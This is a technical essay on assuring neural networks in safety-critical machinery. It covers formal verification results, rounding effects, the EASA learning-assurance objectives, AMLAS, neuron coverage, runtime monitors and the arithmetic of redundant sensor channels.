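| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life, up to 262,000 parameters | Estimate stays in range, or moves the right way, as sensor readings change | All 62 settled: 45 hold, 17 do not |
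| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, up to 3.8 million parameters | Same class after a small change to the pixels | 160 of 200 settled: 127 hold, 33 do not |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same class after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | All 18 proved |
| Reduced YOLO object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object after a small change | 66 of 72 proved |
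| Traffic sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights, up to 1.8 million parameters | Same sign after a change to the pixels | None proved, 36 of 45 violated |

The difficulty of a proof depends less on the network's size than on how many units could be either zero or active within the region, because each of them may force the proof to split into cases. When the region covers only small changes to a picture, most units in even a huge network can remain always zero or always active. One benchmark rewrites networks so that more of their units can switch, which makes the same property harder to prove even though the networks compute the same outputs as before.

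The traffic sign result shows that a high score on an ordinary test does not guarantee that a network's properties can be proved. The most accurate of the three classifiers got 96% of its German test pictures right, but no tool could prove any property for any of the three, and the winning tool found violations of most of the properties.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but they usually lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 84% for one network that classifies small colour pictures. It is provably right on 66% of pictures even if every pixel value changes by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Neither network would be much use to a factory that needs a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Each proof also covers only one picture and small changes to it, so the percentages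 are still statistics about a sample, with the same sampling problems as ordinary tests.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every step, so the order of operations can affect the result. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, subtracting 100,000,000 from 100,000,000 and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding the 1 before subtracting gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it down to 100,000,000.

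Verifiers also round their own calculations. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated error at intervals, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers.

A verifier that corrects for its own rounding may still bound only the network's exact output, which can differ from the output a real computer produces. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) draw this distinction in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that detect the precision or order of the operations around them and behave differently as a result, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a network, so for most safety cases the greater concern is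 an output that only just meets its limit. Engineers can deal with that by proving a stricter limit than they need. A factory that buys its network from a supplier it does not trust has more reason to worry about hidden triggers.

Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from one established tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner. They recorded none from Vibecheck, but a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, while the winner managed 123. Nobody has contradicted ACT, but the people who set those queries had removed most of the ones with counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose false proofs. ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, so its 200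 vision transformer proofs are worth checking.

An assessor would have more reason to trust a proof if the verifier wrote it out for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, a developer who relies on a proof should at least run a second verifier that shares little code with the first.

### Small changes and real ones

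Most image properties are about local robustness. If *x* is a picture and *δ* a small number, the property requires the network to give the same class to every picture in which no pixel value differs from *x* by more than *δ*. This is easy to write down, but it covers few of the changes that happen in a factory. With *δ* at 1/255, it covers a worker's overalls becoming very slightly darker. A change from white overalls (0.9) to dark grey (0.25) is about 166 times *δ*. A worker who takes one step sideways also changes many pixels by more than *δ*.

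Robustness also has no value if the original answer is wrong, because a network can miss a worker consistently across the whole region.

Some researchers replace pixel changes with physical ones. A benchmark for indoor robots covers every small movement of the camera, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 queries. However, these movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, and knocking the carriage's camera with a broom would move it much further. Other benchmarks put an image-generating network in front of the one under test. A verifier can then cover every picture that the generator produces from a few inputs, such as an aircraft's position on a taxiway and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This allows larger and more realistic changes, but the proof does not cover pictures that the generator cannot produce. If the generator's training data included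 no dark overalls, it may never produce a picture of them.

The factory's actual requirement is that the network detect a person in every picture that contains one, but a verifier cannot check this without a mathematical definition of a person. Proofs about vision therefore start from individual pictures that people have labelled.

### From the trained model to the deployed code

Separately, the code on the carriage may not compute what the trained model computes, because it rounds weights or approximates mathematical functions differently. An engineer could repeat every test on the carriage's computer or reproduce the training software bit for bit. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for aircraft that takes less work.

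They begin with the measurements that the trained model has passed and ask how much its outputs could change before it failed one of them. For the largest error, the calculation is simple. If *f* is the true value, *f*₁ the trained model's output and *f*₂ the deployed code's output, then for every input

|*f* − *f*₂| ≤ |*f* − *f*₁| + |*f*₁ − *f*₂|

One of their networks estimates the weight of a helicopter. Its largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so the code could differ from the model by about 0.44. Other measurements allowed smaller differences. The strictest was *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. It was 0.841 and the minimum was 0.83, so the difference had to stay below 0.008.

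On the embedded processor, the largest difference over 4,288 test samples was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. A version using 16-bit floating-point numbers also passed, with a difference of 0.003. Versions using 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed, as did one using a less precise 16-bit format. A second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, gave similar results.

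If no output differs by more than the limit, the deployed code provably passes the same measurements on the same data. Whether the outputs stay within the limit has only been tested, because Valot and colleagues measured the differences on samples and left a sound proof to future work. By the zero-failure bound, 4,288 independent samples show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 input in 1,400 exceeds the limit. The huge margin makes a difference above the limit unlikely for an ordinary network, but the samples could easily miss the kind of hidden trigger that Szász and colleagues built.

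Engineers could apply a verifier's proof about the trained model to the code on the real machine if they had a bound, valid for every input, on how much the two outputs differ. For example, if the model's *y* never exceeds 1 and the code's *y* never differs from it by more than 0.008, the code's *y* never exceeds 1.008.

Valot and colleagues also define four levels at which a description can match the model. The first gives only the mathematics, the second adds number formats, the third fixes the order of operations, and the fourth specifies how the compiler and processor carry them out. A more detailed match leaves a smaller difference to allow for but takes more effort to achieve. They chose the widely used file format ONNX for the description, but it sometimes lacks critical details even at the first level. None of the open-source code generators they considered could handle the weight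 estimator's main type of layer, so they rebuilt that network by hand in a tool for safety-critical software.

Networks for images often need special hardware, which makes this step harder. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) wrote a new compiler for a programmable chip because the existing one transformed networks in so many ways that engineers struggled to trace the result. Their compiler saves the output of each step for inspection. They have used it to run a small image classifier, but only on simulators. The chip multiplies 8-bit integers and reduces its 32-bit sums to 8 bits for output. Since both helicopter networks failed with 10-bit integers, engineers would have to check that a network on this chip still meets its limits.

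### Objectives that a proof can meet

DO-178C already has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, under which an applicant can use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. For a learned component, the scope depends on the objective:

| Objective | What a proof can replace | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The software satisfies its requirements | Tests of a stated property, throughout the stated region | Requirements that nobody has expressed mathematically |
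| The software copes with abnormal inputs | Tests of out-of-range sensor values or small disturbances | Disturbances that the region leaves out |
| The software does nothing unintended | Structural coverage, if the specification fixes the output for every input | Everything outside the proved properties, if it does not |
| The deployed code matches the design | Repeated tests on the target computer, if the error bound holds for every input | The bound itself, where engineers have only sampled it |
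| The requirements are correct and complete | Nothing | The whole objective |

For the first objective, a proof is better evidence than the tests the standards require. A proof covers all inputs, whereas requirements-based tests check a conventional program on only a few chosen ones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* makes a similar point about EASA's guidance, which calls for stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain. No finite set of tests can establish such stability for a large input space.

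The factory could use such a proof if it changed the network's task. A laser scanner could measure the distance and speed of anything on the rail, and a small network could use those two numbers and the carriage's own speed to decide when to brake. Engineers could write "brake whenever the stopping distance exceeds the gap" as an inequality and prove that the network satisfies it for every combination of the three inputs. They would still need other evidence that the scanner detects a person in dark grey.

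## Records of data and training, and measures of test coverage

A factory that keeps the camera network can test it on people held out of training and prove a few properties for inputs close to individual pictures. It can also keep records of how it collected the pictures, labelled them and trained the network. These records can show how many workers in dark grey appear in the training pictures and whether the test set contains enough of them to reveal a weakness, but not that the network detects them. The statistical bounds assume that the test pictures are independent, correctly labelled and typical of use, and the records are the main evidence that they are.

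### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In aviation, this kind of evidence is called learning assurance. In the EASA definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it means planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and must generalise and withstand disturbances well enough. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, says the process must be examined because a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning that produced it.

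Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements and design run down the left side and tests run up the right, each test checking the design step opposite. In a 2020 study, EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W. The first V starts with data requirements, continues through training, and ends with verifying the trained model. The second starts with converting the model and ends with verifying it on the computer that will run it.

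EASA's concept paper of March 2024 divides the W into numbered objectives and suggests ways to meet each one. The objective numbers below come from that edition and may change, because EASA (2026) has since released a further edition for comment. The newer edition also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

### From data requirements to a verified model

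Under objective DA-03, the developer lists the parameters of the operational design domain, their ranges and how they depend on each other. The carriage's list might include distance, lighting, clothing brightness, posture and camera blur. DA-04 adds requirements for the data, such as rules for their origin, resolution and labelling. Under DA-07, specialists review the list for completeness. A maintenance worker on that review might mention that people kneel on the rail to tighten bolts, but if nobody mentions it, that posture will be missing from every later step.

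The developer then collects pictures (DM-01), labels them (DM-02) and verifies the result (DM-07). One suggested check for completeness is to divide the domain into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and count the pictures in each. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions with four values each make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, cells, so 100,000 pictures would leave over 90% of them empty. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness requires several methods and, in most cases, a lot of expert work.

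Representativeness is easier to test, at least for a condition that someone has listed. Suppose a survey finds that 2% of the people who cross the rail wear dark grey. A set of 5,000 pictures of people should then include about 100 in dark grey, but the developer finds only 60. A chi-square test adds up (count − expected)² / expected over the groups:

(60 − 100)² / 100 + (4,940 − 4,900)² / 4,900 ≈ 16.3

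In a properly drawn sample, this figure would exceed 6.6 by chance only 1% of the time, so the developer has good reason to find out who is missing. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. A representative set of 5,000 has 100 people in dark grey, and even if the network detects all of them, the zero-failure bound supports only the claim that its miss rate for that group is below about 3%. EASA wants both qualities in the training, validation and test sets. A developer can come closer to achieving both by adding pictures of rare groups and recording how common each group is, so that testers can weight the results.

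DM-06 requires the training, validation and test sets to meet the independence requirements that the developer wrote earlier. For safety-related uses, EASA suggests that the test set share no data point with the other two. This condition is weak for video, because randomly splitting the frames of each crossing between the sets satisfies it, yet almost every test frame then has a nearly identical frame in the training set. Keeping all frames of a crossing in one set avoids this problem. Splitting by person also tests whether the network works on people who don't appear in the training set.

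LM-02 covers training choices such as the loss function and the starting weights, and LM-05 covers the training curves. LM-11 is more revealing because it covers how stable the learning is. A developer could retrain the three-line network on different halves of the pictures. Few pictures showed dark clothes, so the weight of 0.6 would probably change much more between runs than the weight for bright clothes. That would be a warning about the data, even if the developer didn't know the right value of the weight.

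LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA concedes that bounds based on training are usually too loose for large networks and points to bounds obtained during testing instead, so meeting this objective again depends on large held-out tests.

The developer next measures the model's performance on the test set (LM-09), checks the model against its requirements (LM-10), and tests it with sensor noise, edge cases and bad conditions such as fog (LM-12 and LM-13). If the results are poor and the developer changes the data or the training in response, EASA says a new test set may be necessary. For the carriage, that could mean another three years of crossings.

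### From the trained model to the carriage

The second V starts with a description of the finished model (LM-15). It covers what an engineer needs to implement the model but, as Valot and colleagues note, omits training details such as the learning rate and the loss function. The developer sets tolerances for differences between the trained and converted models (IMP-01), validates each conversion (IMP-04), and assesses differences between the two computers (IMP-07). The developer then runs the test pictures through the converted model (IMP-08), followed by integration tests with the real camera attached (IMP-11).

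Configuration management (CM-01) covers the code, the data sets and the tools that transformed them. If the carriage hits someone two years later, investigators can then recover the exact images used to develop the version on board. DM-08, the last step in the process, is a second review of the data and the operational design domain after the converted model has passed its tests.

### The aerospace standard that is still a draft

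The committees that wrote the "statement of concerns" have been turning these ideas into a standard, ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE, which is not yet published. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, an August 2025 presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave a target publication date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

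The 2025 draft covers supervised models in aircraft and air traffic systems, provided the models stay fixed in use. Applicants can use it only if their hazard assessment gives DAL C, the middle of the five levels, or lower. The first issue excludes information security and human factors, and a second issue should add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. If an aircraft used a camera to spot ground crew while taxiing, the constituent would include both the network and the code that crops and brightens each picture. This boundary is sensible because a mistake in the brightening code could cause the system to miss someone in dark clothes, just as a bad weight in the network could.

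The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. That holds only if there are thresholds for the right groups. The network described earlier, which met its average target but missed one worker about twice a year, would pass a single overall threshold.

### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

Researchers at the University of York, including Hawkins and Habli, published a method called AMLAS in 2021. It has much the same content as the first V and most of the second, but organises it differently. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument supported by the evidence from that stage, and together these arguments form an assurance case for the component.

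| AMLAS stage | What the factory would write down |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The network must report a person within three metres, inside its share of the 200 milliseconds |
| 2. Safety requirements for the model | A maximum miss rate per crossing, and the light levels, postures and clothing for which it must hold |
| 3. Data management | Why the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, with separate sets for development, internal tests and verification |
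| 4. Model learning | Why the team chose this network and loss function, and what happened in the versions it rejected |
| 5. Model verification | Results on pictures the developers never had, and proofs where they are possible |
| 6. Deployment | Tests on the carriage, and what the system does when an assumption fails, such as a clean lens |

Stage 2 is the hardest to complete for the camera. The factory has to justify why a given miss rate under given conditions is low enough for the carriage to stop in time, and an assessor can challenge that reasoning directly. Under a list of objectives, the developer may never write that reasoning down.

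ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, does a similar job for cars alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full international standard. Its safety life cycle begins with requirements on the AI system and a definition of its possible inputs, and ends with an assurance argument that developers maintain while the cars are on the road. Data sets have their own life cycle of requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance.

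If a car maker's testers find that its neural network misses people in dark grey, the team does a safety analysis and may suspect that the data set contains too few pictures of such people. The team then writes a new data requirement, such as 500 pictures in each band of clothing brightness, collects the pictures, retrains the network and repeats the tests. This process lets developers get from a failed test to a specific repair, as they could with conventional code. The diagnosis is less certain, though, because the cause is a hypothesis until the retrained network does better.

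### Worked applications

A few teams have applied these methods to an example. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) applied all of AMLAS to a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system in a simulator, and published the complete safety case with the software. They deliberately chose a minimal operational design domain. They report that AMLAS gives high-level guidance and that teams have to work out the details for each case, so two teams could follow it and produce evidence of very different strength.

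*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a procedure for deriving the operational design domain, the step where a reviewer might forget a case such as the kneeling worker. It applies the procedure to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables. The resulting description was more detailed than other published descriptions of the same use. The added detail gives reviewers more to check, but testing whether it makes a network safer would require developing one network from each description and comparing their failures.

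*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) tries out the second V on a helicopter weight estimator. Earlier work had set requirements for the converted model as thresholds on its performance figures. The new study adds confidence intervals, calculated by bootstrapping, in which engineers draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the figure. They do this thousands of times to see how much the figure varies.

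Variation between resamples matters when a score only narrowly exceeds the minimum. In work by Valot and colleagues, a weight estimator scored 0.841 on one measure against a minimum of 0.83. If the score varied between resamples with a standard deviation of 0.01, about one resample in seven would fall below the minimum, making the pass much less convincing. An ordinary bootstrap treats the samples as independent, so it would understate the variation if many of them came from the same few flights.

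In *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns*, Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) list known weaknesses of machine learning and ask the developer to demonstrate that each is absent. Their case study is a driverless regional train. This approach is easier to audit than a general claim of good practice because each concern needs its own evidence, but the argument doesn't cover weaknesses missing from the list.

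### Neuron coverage

Process records describe the data and the training, but not how thoroughly the tests exercised the network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage to measure this. It counts a unit as active if at least one test pushes the unit's output above a threshold.

Tests with white and black overalls gave the three-line network full neuron coverage but missed its fault. *DeepGauge* (2018) describes a finer measure, which divides the range of outputs that each unit produced during training into sections. Full coverage then requires a test in every section. Suppose the unit for dark clothes, *b*, produced outputs between 0 and 0.4 during training, and testers use sections 0.05 wide. Any test in the section from 0.25 to 0.30 gives a score between 0.15 and 0.18, too low to stop the carriage, so full coverage by this measure would expose the fault.

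It works here because *b* stands for something a person can describe and arrange. In a network with thousands of units, nobody knows what picture would put a given unit into a given section. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found that natural pictures fill the finely divided space very sparsely, while adversarial pictures, which someone has altered to fool the network, turn up throughout it. They concluded that the faults earlier reports credited to high coverage were probably found because the tests searched for adversarial pictures, not because coverage was high.

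Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term that rewards activating more units to standard methods for generating adversarial images. The new test sets found fewer defects, though they should have found more if coverage were a good guide. The images also looked less natural, and the network's wrong answers were concentrated in fewer classes.

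Yan and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests generated to raise coverage uncovered fewer defects than tests generated by following the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Yang, Shi and colleagues replicated this result in 2022 with a larger network and sharper images.

Those experiments mostly involved altered pictures, but ordinary ones matter more in a factory. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2023), Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested five networks on natural inputs from four data sets. They grouped similar mistakes, so 50 pictures of the same problem counted as one fault. The variety of pictures in a test set was a far better guide to the number of faults found than the coverage measures were, and took less computing. Measuring variety suits the carriage, where a tester can look at a varied set of pictures and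 see what is missing.

Neuron coverage therefore can't replace structural coverage as evidence that testing is complete. Structural coverage isn't a strong predictor of fault detection either. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection among suites of the same size. But reviewers can also use code coverage to find and read the specific lines that no test has reached, and they have nothing comparable to read when a unit in a network is inactive.

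### Coverage of operating conditions

Testers can instead measure how much of the operational design domain they have covered. Since they can't test all 1,048,576 combinations of ten conditions with four values each, they can aim for every pair of values. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair of conditions has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values:

45 × 16 = 720

One picture covers 45 of the 720 pairs. For example, a picture of someone kneeling in dark grey at dusk covers kneeling with dark grey, kneeling with dusk, dark grey with dusk, and 42 others. Covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 pictures, and standard tools can do it with about 30. EASA includes coverage of all pairs of parameters among the checks that testing is complete, both for the trained model (LM-16) and for the constituent on its final hardware (IMP-12).

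The method comes from conventional software, where evidence supports it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failure reports from several kinds of program and found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most failures, and that none needed more than six. This may be because programmers write branches that depend on a few variables at a time. A network combines every pixel in every calculation, so the finding may not apply to networks.

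If the carriage's network fails only for people who are kneeling and wearing dark grey at dusk, pair coverage may well miss the failure. There are 120 × 64 = 7,680 combinations of three values. Thirty pictures contain at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of them, so more than half are untested.

Wide bands can also hide failures. With four equal bands of clothing brightness, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.25 and includes both black (0.1) and dark grey (0.25). A tester can cover that band with black overalls, which the three-line network detects, and record every pair as complete without testing dark grey. EASA leaves the choice of bands to the applicant, so an assessor should ask how the developer chose them and whether the network behaves the same way throughout each band.

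A single success is also weak evidence about a miss rate. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for each of the 720 pairs, testers need 2,995 people in each pair. If the conditions were spread evenly, 16 × 2,995, or about 48,000 people, would be enough, because each person counts towards 45 pairs. Conditions at real crossings are much less evenly distributed. Pair coverage is better for finding gaps in a test set than for measuring reliability, and for that purpose it takes little effort and is worth doing.

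### Does a good process show a good product?

A developer could meet every objective in the W-shaped process and still produce a network that steers a vehicle into people. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, learning assurance aims for confidence equivalent to that of conventional processes such as DO-178C, but stating that aim doesn't show that it has been met. The usual reply is that conventional software has the same gap between process and product, which Habli and colleagues described.

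The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the two gaps are the same size, and there are reasons to think the new one is larger. Many steps in the conventional process involve inspecting the product itself. A reviewer reading the code that will run may see a mistake in it, while a reviewer reading a data record has to guess how the data affected the product. Conventional methods have also been used in aircraft for decades, and that service history provides a great deal of evidence, though it is indirect.

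Records of data and training are more useful for finding faults than for giving reassurance. If they show no pictures of people in dark grey, an assessor has a strong reason to reject the network before anyone runs a test. If they show 500 such pictures, the network may still not have learned from them. Labelling records are likewise more useful for finding faults, since they can show that labellers worked too fast to be careful, which casts doubt on the test score.

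The effect of a development requirement on failures can be measured more easily for learned components than for hand-written software. Few organisations could pay fifty teams to write the same program with code review and fifty more to write it without. But a factory could train fifty small networks on data that meet a minimum for each clothing band and fifty on data that don't, then test all hundred on the same held-out people. If the first group missed half as many workers in dark grey, the data requirement would have a known effect, unlike most entries in the tables of IEC 61508.

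Such an experiment could only measure the value of checking conditions that somebody had listed. The same list often guides the collection of pictures, the check for completeness and the count of pairs. If it leaves out kneeling, all three can come out perfect and will appear to confirm each other. A second list would help if it were written by people who haven't seen the first, using accident reports and a few days of watching the rail. The number of conditions that appear on only one list gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both.

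## Monitors, redundancy and other design measures

Even if nobody can list every condition in which the network might miss a person, the factory can design the carriage so that a miss does not cause a collision. The evidence then comes largely from the equipment around the network, most of which engineers can build and check by conventional means.

### A monitor and a fallback

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a component during use and triggers a safe response, called the fallback, if something is wrong. The carriage could have a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object on the rail, and a short conventional program that applies the brakes if the object is too close. The network would normally brake when a person is three metres away, and the monitor would act only if the network had not braked.

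The monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. At speed *v*, with a delay *T* and a deceleration *a*, the carriage needs a distance of

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/2*a*

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres. A trigger distance of 1.6 metres leaves a margin of 0.2 metres. "Brake if the distance is below 1.6 metres" is a complete requirement for the program, so reviewers can trace it to the code and testers can test distances on both sides of the limit. The scanner needs separate evidence, for example that it detects a leg in dark fabric, which may reflect little laser light.

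In aviation, this arrangement is called run-time assurance. ASTM's *F3269-21* (2021), a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, covers functions that were not developed to aerospace standards, such as a machine-learning autopilot. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim as keeping the learned component's unexpected behaviour from affecting safety. In NASA flight tests of small drones that Ancel (2024) describes, the safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot, and either the system or the pilot could start an emergency manoeuvre.

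*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report for the FAA, is more reserved about run-time assurance. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024 and assessed run-time assurance alongside other ways of checking AI and reducing its risks. The report concludes that aviation still needs standards and certification processes specific to AI, and it recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

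### Bounding what the network can do

Some measures restrict the network's outputs without checking whether they are right. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system with a limit on its steering force. The driver can probably correct any mistake within the limit, but no driver could correct an extreme turn of the wheel, so the limiter has to meet ASIL D. It can do so without complex perception.

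For the carriage, a speed limit of 1 metre per second would shorten the stopping distance from 1.4 metres to 0.45. But an output limit cannot guard against a wrong answer of "no person", because that answer is usually right and the system has to allow it. Output limits therefore work better for components that control something than for components that detect something.

Engineers can also combine the network with a simple formula by having the carriage always apply whichever braking force is greater, the network's or the one that the stopping-distance formula requires. The network can then brake earlier or harder than the formula requires, but never less. If the formula and the distance measurement are right, the carriage stops in time whatever the network's weights are. This works because extra braking is harmless for a carriage alone on its rail, though it would be riskier for a car with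 a lorry close behind.

A safety net is a stricter version for networks that imitate a table. It adds a backup table of corrections, like the one in the ACAS Xu box study. For *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center used the errors found by their grid check to build a safety net for each of the simplified collision avoidance systems, HCAS and VCAS.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
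|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks | About 2.2 million | About 36 million |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and correction table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the right advice at every grid point. Even a poor network would be acceptable, because it would only require a larger correction table. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system needs one per second.

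The guarantee covers only the grid points. The system rounds the aircraft's position to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. HCAS has 41 values for each angle. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At the maximum range of 56,000 feet, that is about 4,400 feet sideways.

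The memory saving is also smaller than it appears, because the researchers compare their safety nets with the 4 GiB or more that the real system's tables need, and HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real system. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than either safety net. Compression matters more at full scale, where the researchers estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of the horizontal system, but they have not yet built a safety net at that scale.

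### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. One method records which units of the network were active for the training pictures and raises an alarm if a new picture produces a very different pattern. Another uses a second network that compresses each picture and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the picture and its copy suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

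These methods measure how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the network makes an error. In the three-line network, a worker in dark grey activates the same unit as one in black, so the pattern of active units looks normal even though the score is too low to stop the carriage. Conversely, a pallet in a new colour might set off the alarm even though the network handles it correctly.

If engineers set the threshold so that 99% of familiar pictures pass, a camera that takes ten pictures a second will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful as a prompt to slow down or to save a picture for the next round of training, but it is weak as the only protection for a person on the rail.

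### Multiplying failure rates

The case for a monitor often rests on one multiplication. Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a person who steps in front of the carriage, and the monitor misses 1% of those failures:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The 1% must be the share of the network's failures that the monitor misses, not the share of all people. Suppose the monitor is a second camera with its own network. It may miss only 1% of people overall but half of those whom the first network misses, because dark clothes and poor light affect both. The result is then

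1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

This is fifty times worse than the first figure, and the monitor has done no more than halve the number of failures.

Retraining can invalidate the calculation too. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 demands, and nine in ten of its failures are easy to detect. The monitor catches all the easy failures and misses a tenth of the hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 1% and the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000. The developer then retrains the network until only the hard failures remain. The network now fails once in 10,000 demands, but the monitor misses 10% of those failures, so the combined rate is still 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the new failure rate by the old 1% miss rate would wrongly give 1 in a million.

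### Voting among channels

Instead of relying on one monitor, engineers can install three channels with different sensors and brake when at least two of them detect a person. The system then fails only if two or more channels miss the same person. If each misses 1 person in 1,000, independently of the others, the probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 in a million

A common way to allow for shared causes is to assume that a fraction *β* of each channel's failures affects all the channels at once. The probability is then roughly

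*βp* + 3[(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *β* at 10%, the first term is 100 in a million and the second is 2.4 in a million, for a total of about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from shared causes. The table compares three designs under these assumptions. The last column is based on each channel also raising a false alarm in 1 check out of 1,000, independently of the others.

| Design | Misses, independent channels | Misses, 10% shared causes | False alarms |
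|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, either can brake | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 500 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 330,000 |

With shared causes, the third channel does nothing to reduce misses. Its benefit is that the carriage makes far fewer unnecessary stops.

Werling and colleagues use voting to reduce the amount of testing. Their framework is behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In an illustrative example, a camera, a lidar (a laser ranging sensor) and a radar miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, respectively. The researchers estimate each failure probability as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least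 two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000.

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. The paper therefore puts the saving in test data at a factor of 100. This factor is calculated from invented numbers, assuming independence, and does not measure a drop in failures.

A small shared weakness would remove most of the benefit. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is of a kind that two of the sensors both miss. The voting system's failure rate would rise tenfold, to about 1.1 in 10,000. Yet a test with 1,000 pedestrians has a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian, so the three test scores would probably look the same as before.

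Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background, and that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. They therefore estimate performance separately for each dangerous scenario, and model the shared influences in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions affect which others, with a probability for each link. In their main worked example, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. When they simulated the first design, which used three sensors and voting, the risk was about ten times what was allowed for the whole system. Their remedy was an output limit that prevents the car from driving much faster than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

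### Evidence for independence

By the zero-failure bound, testing the voting system directly for a failure rate of 3 in a million takes about a million people. Showing that each channel misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 people, and the same people can be used to test all three channels. Redundancy therefore reduces the number of people needed by a factor of more than 300.

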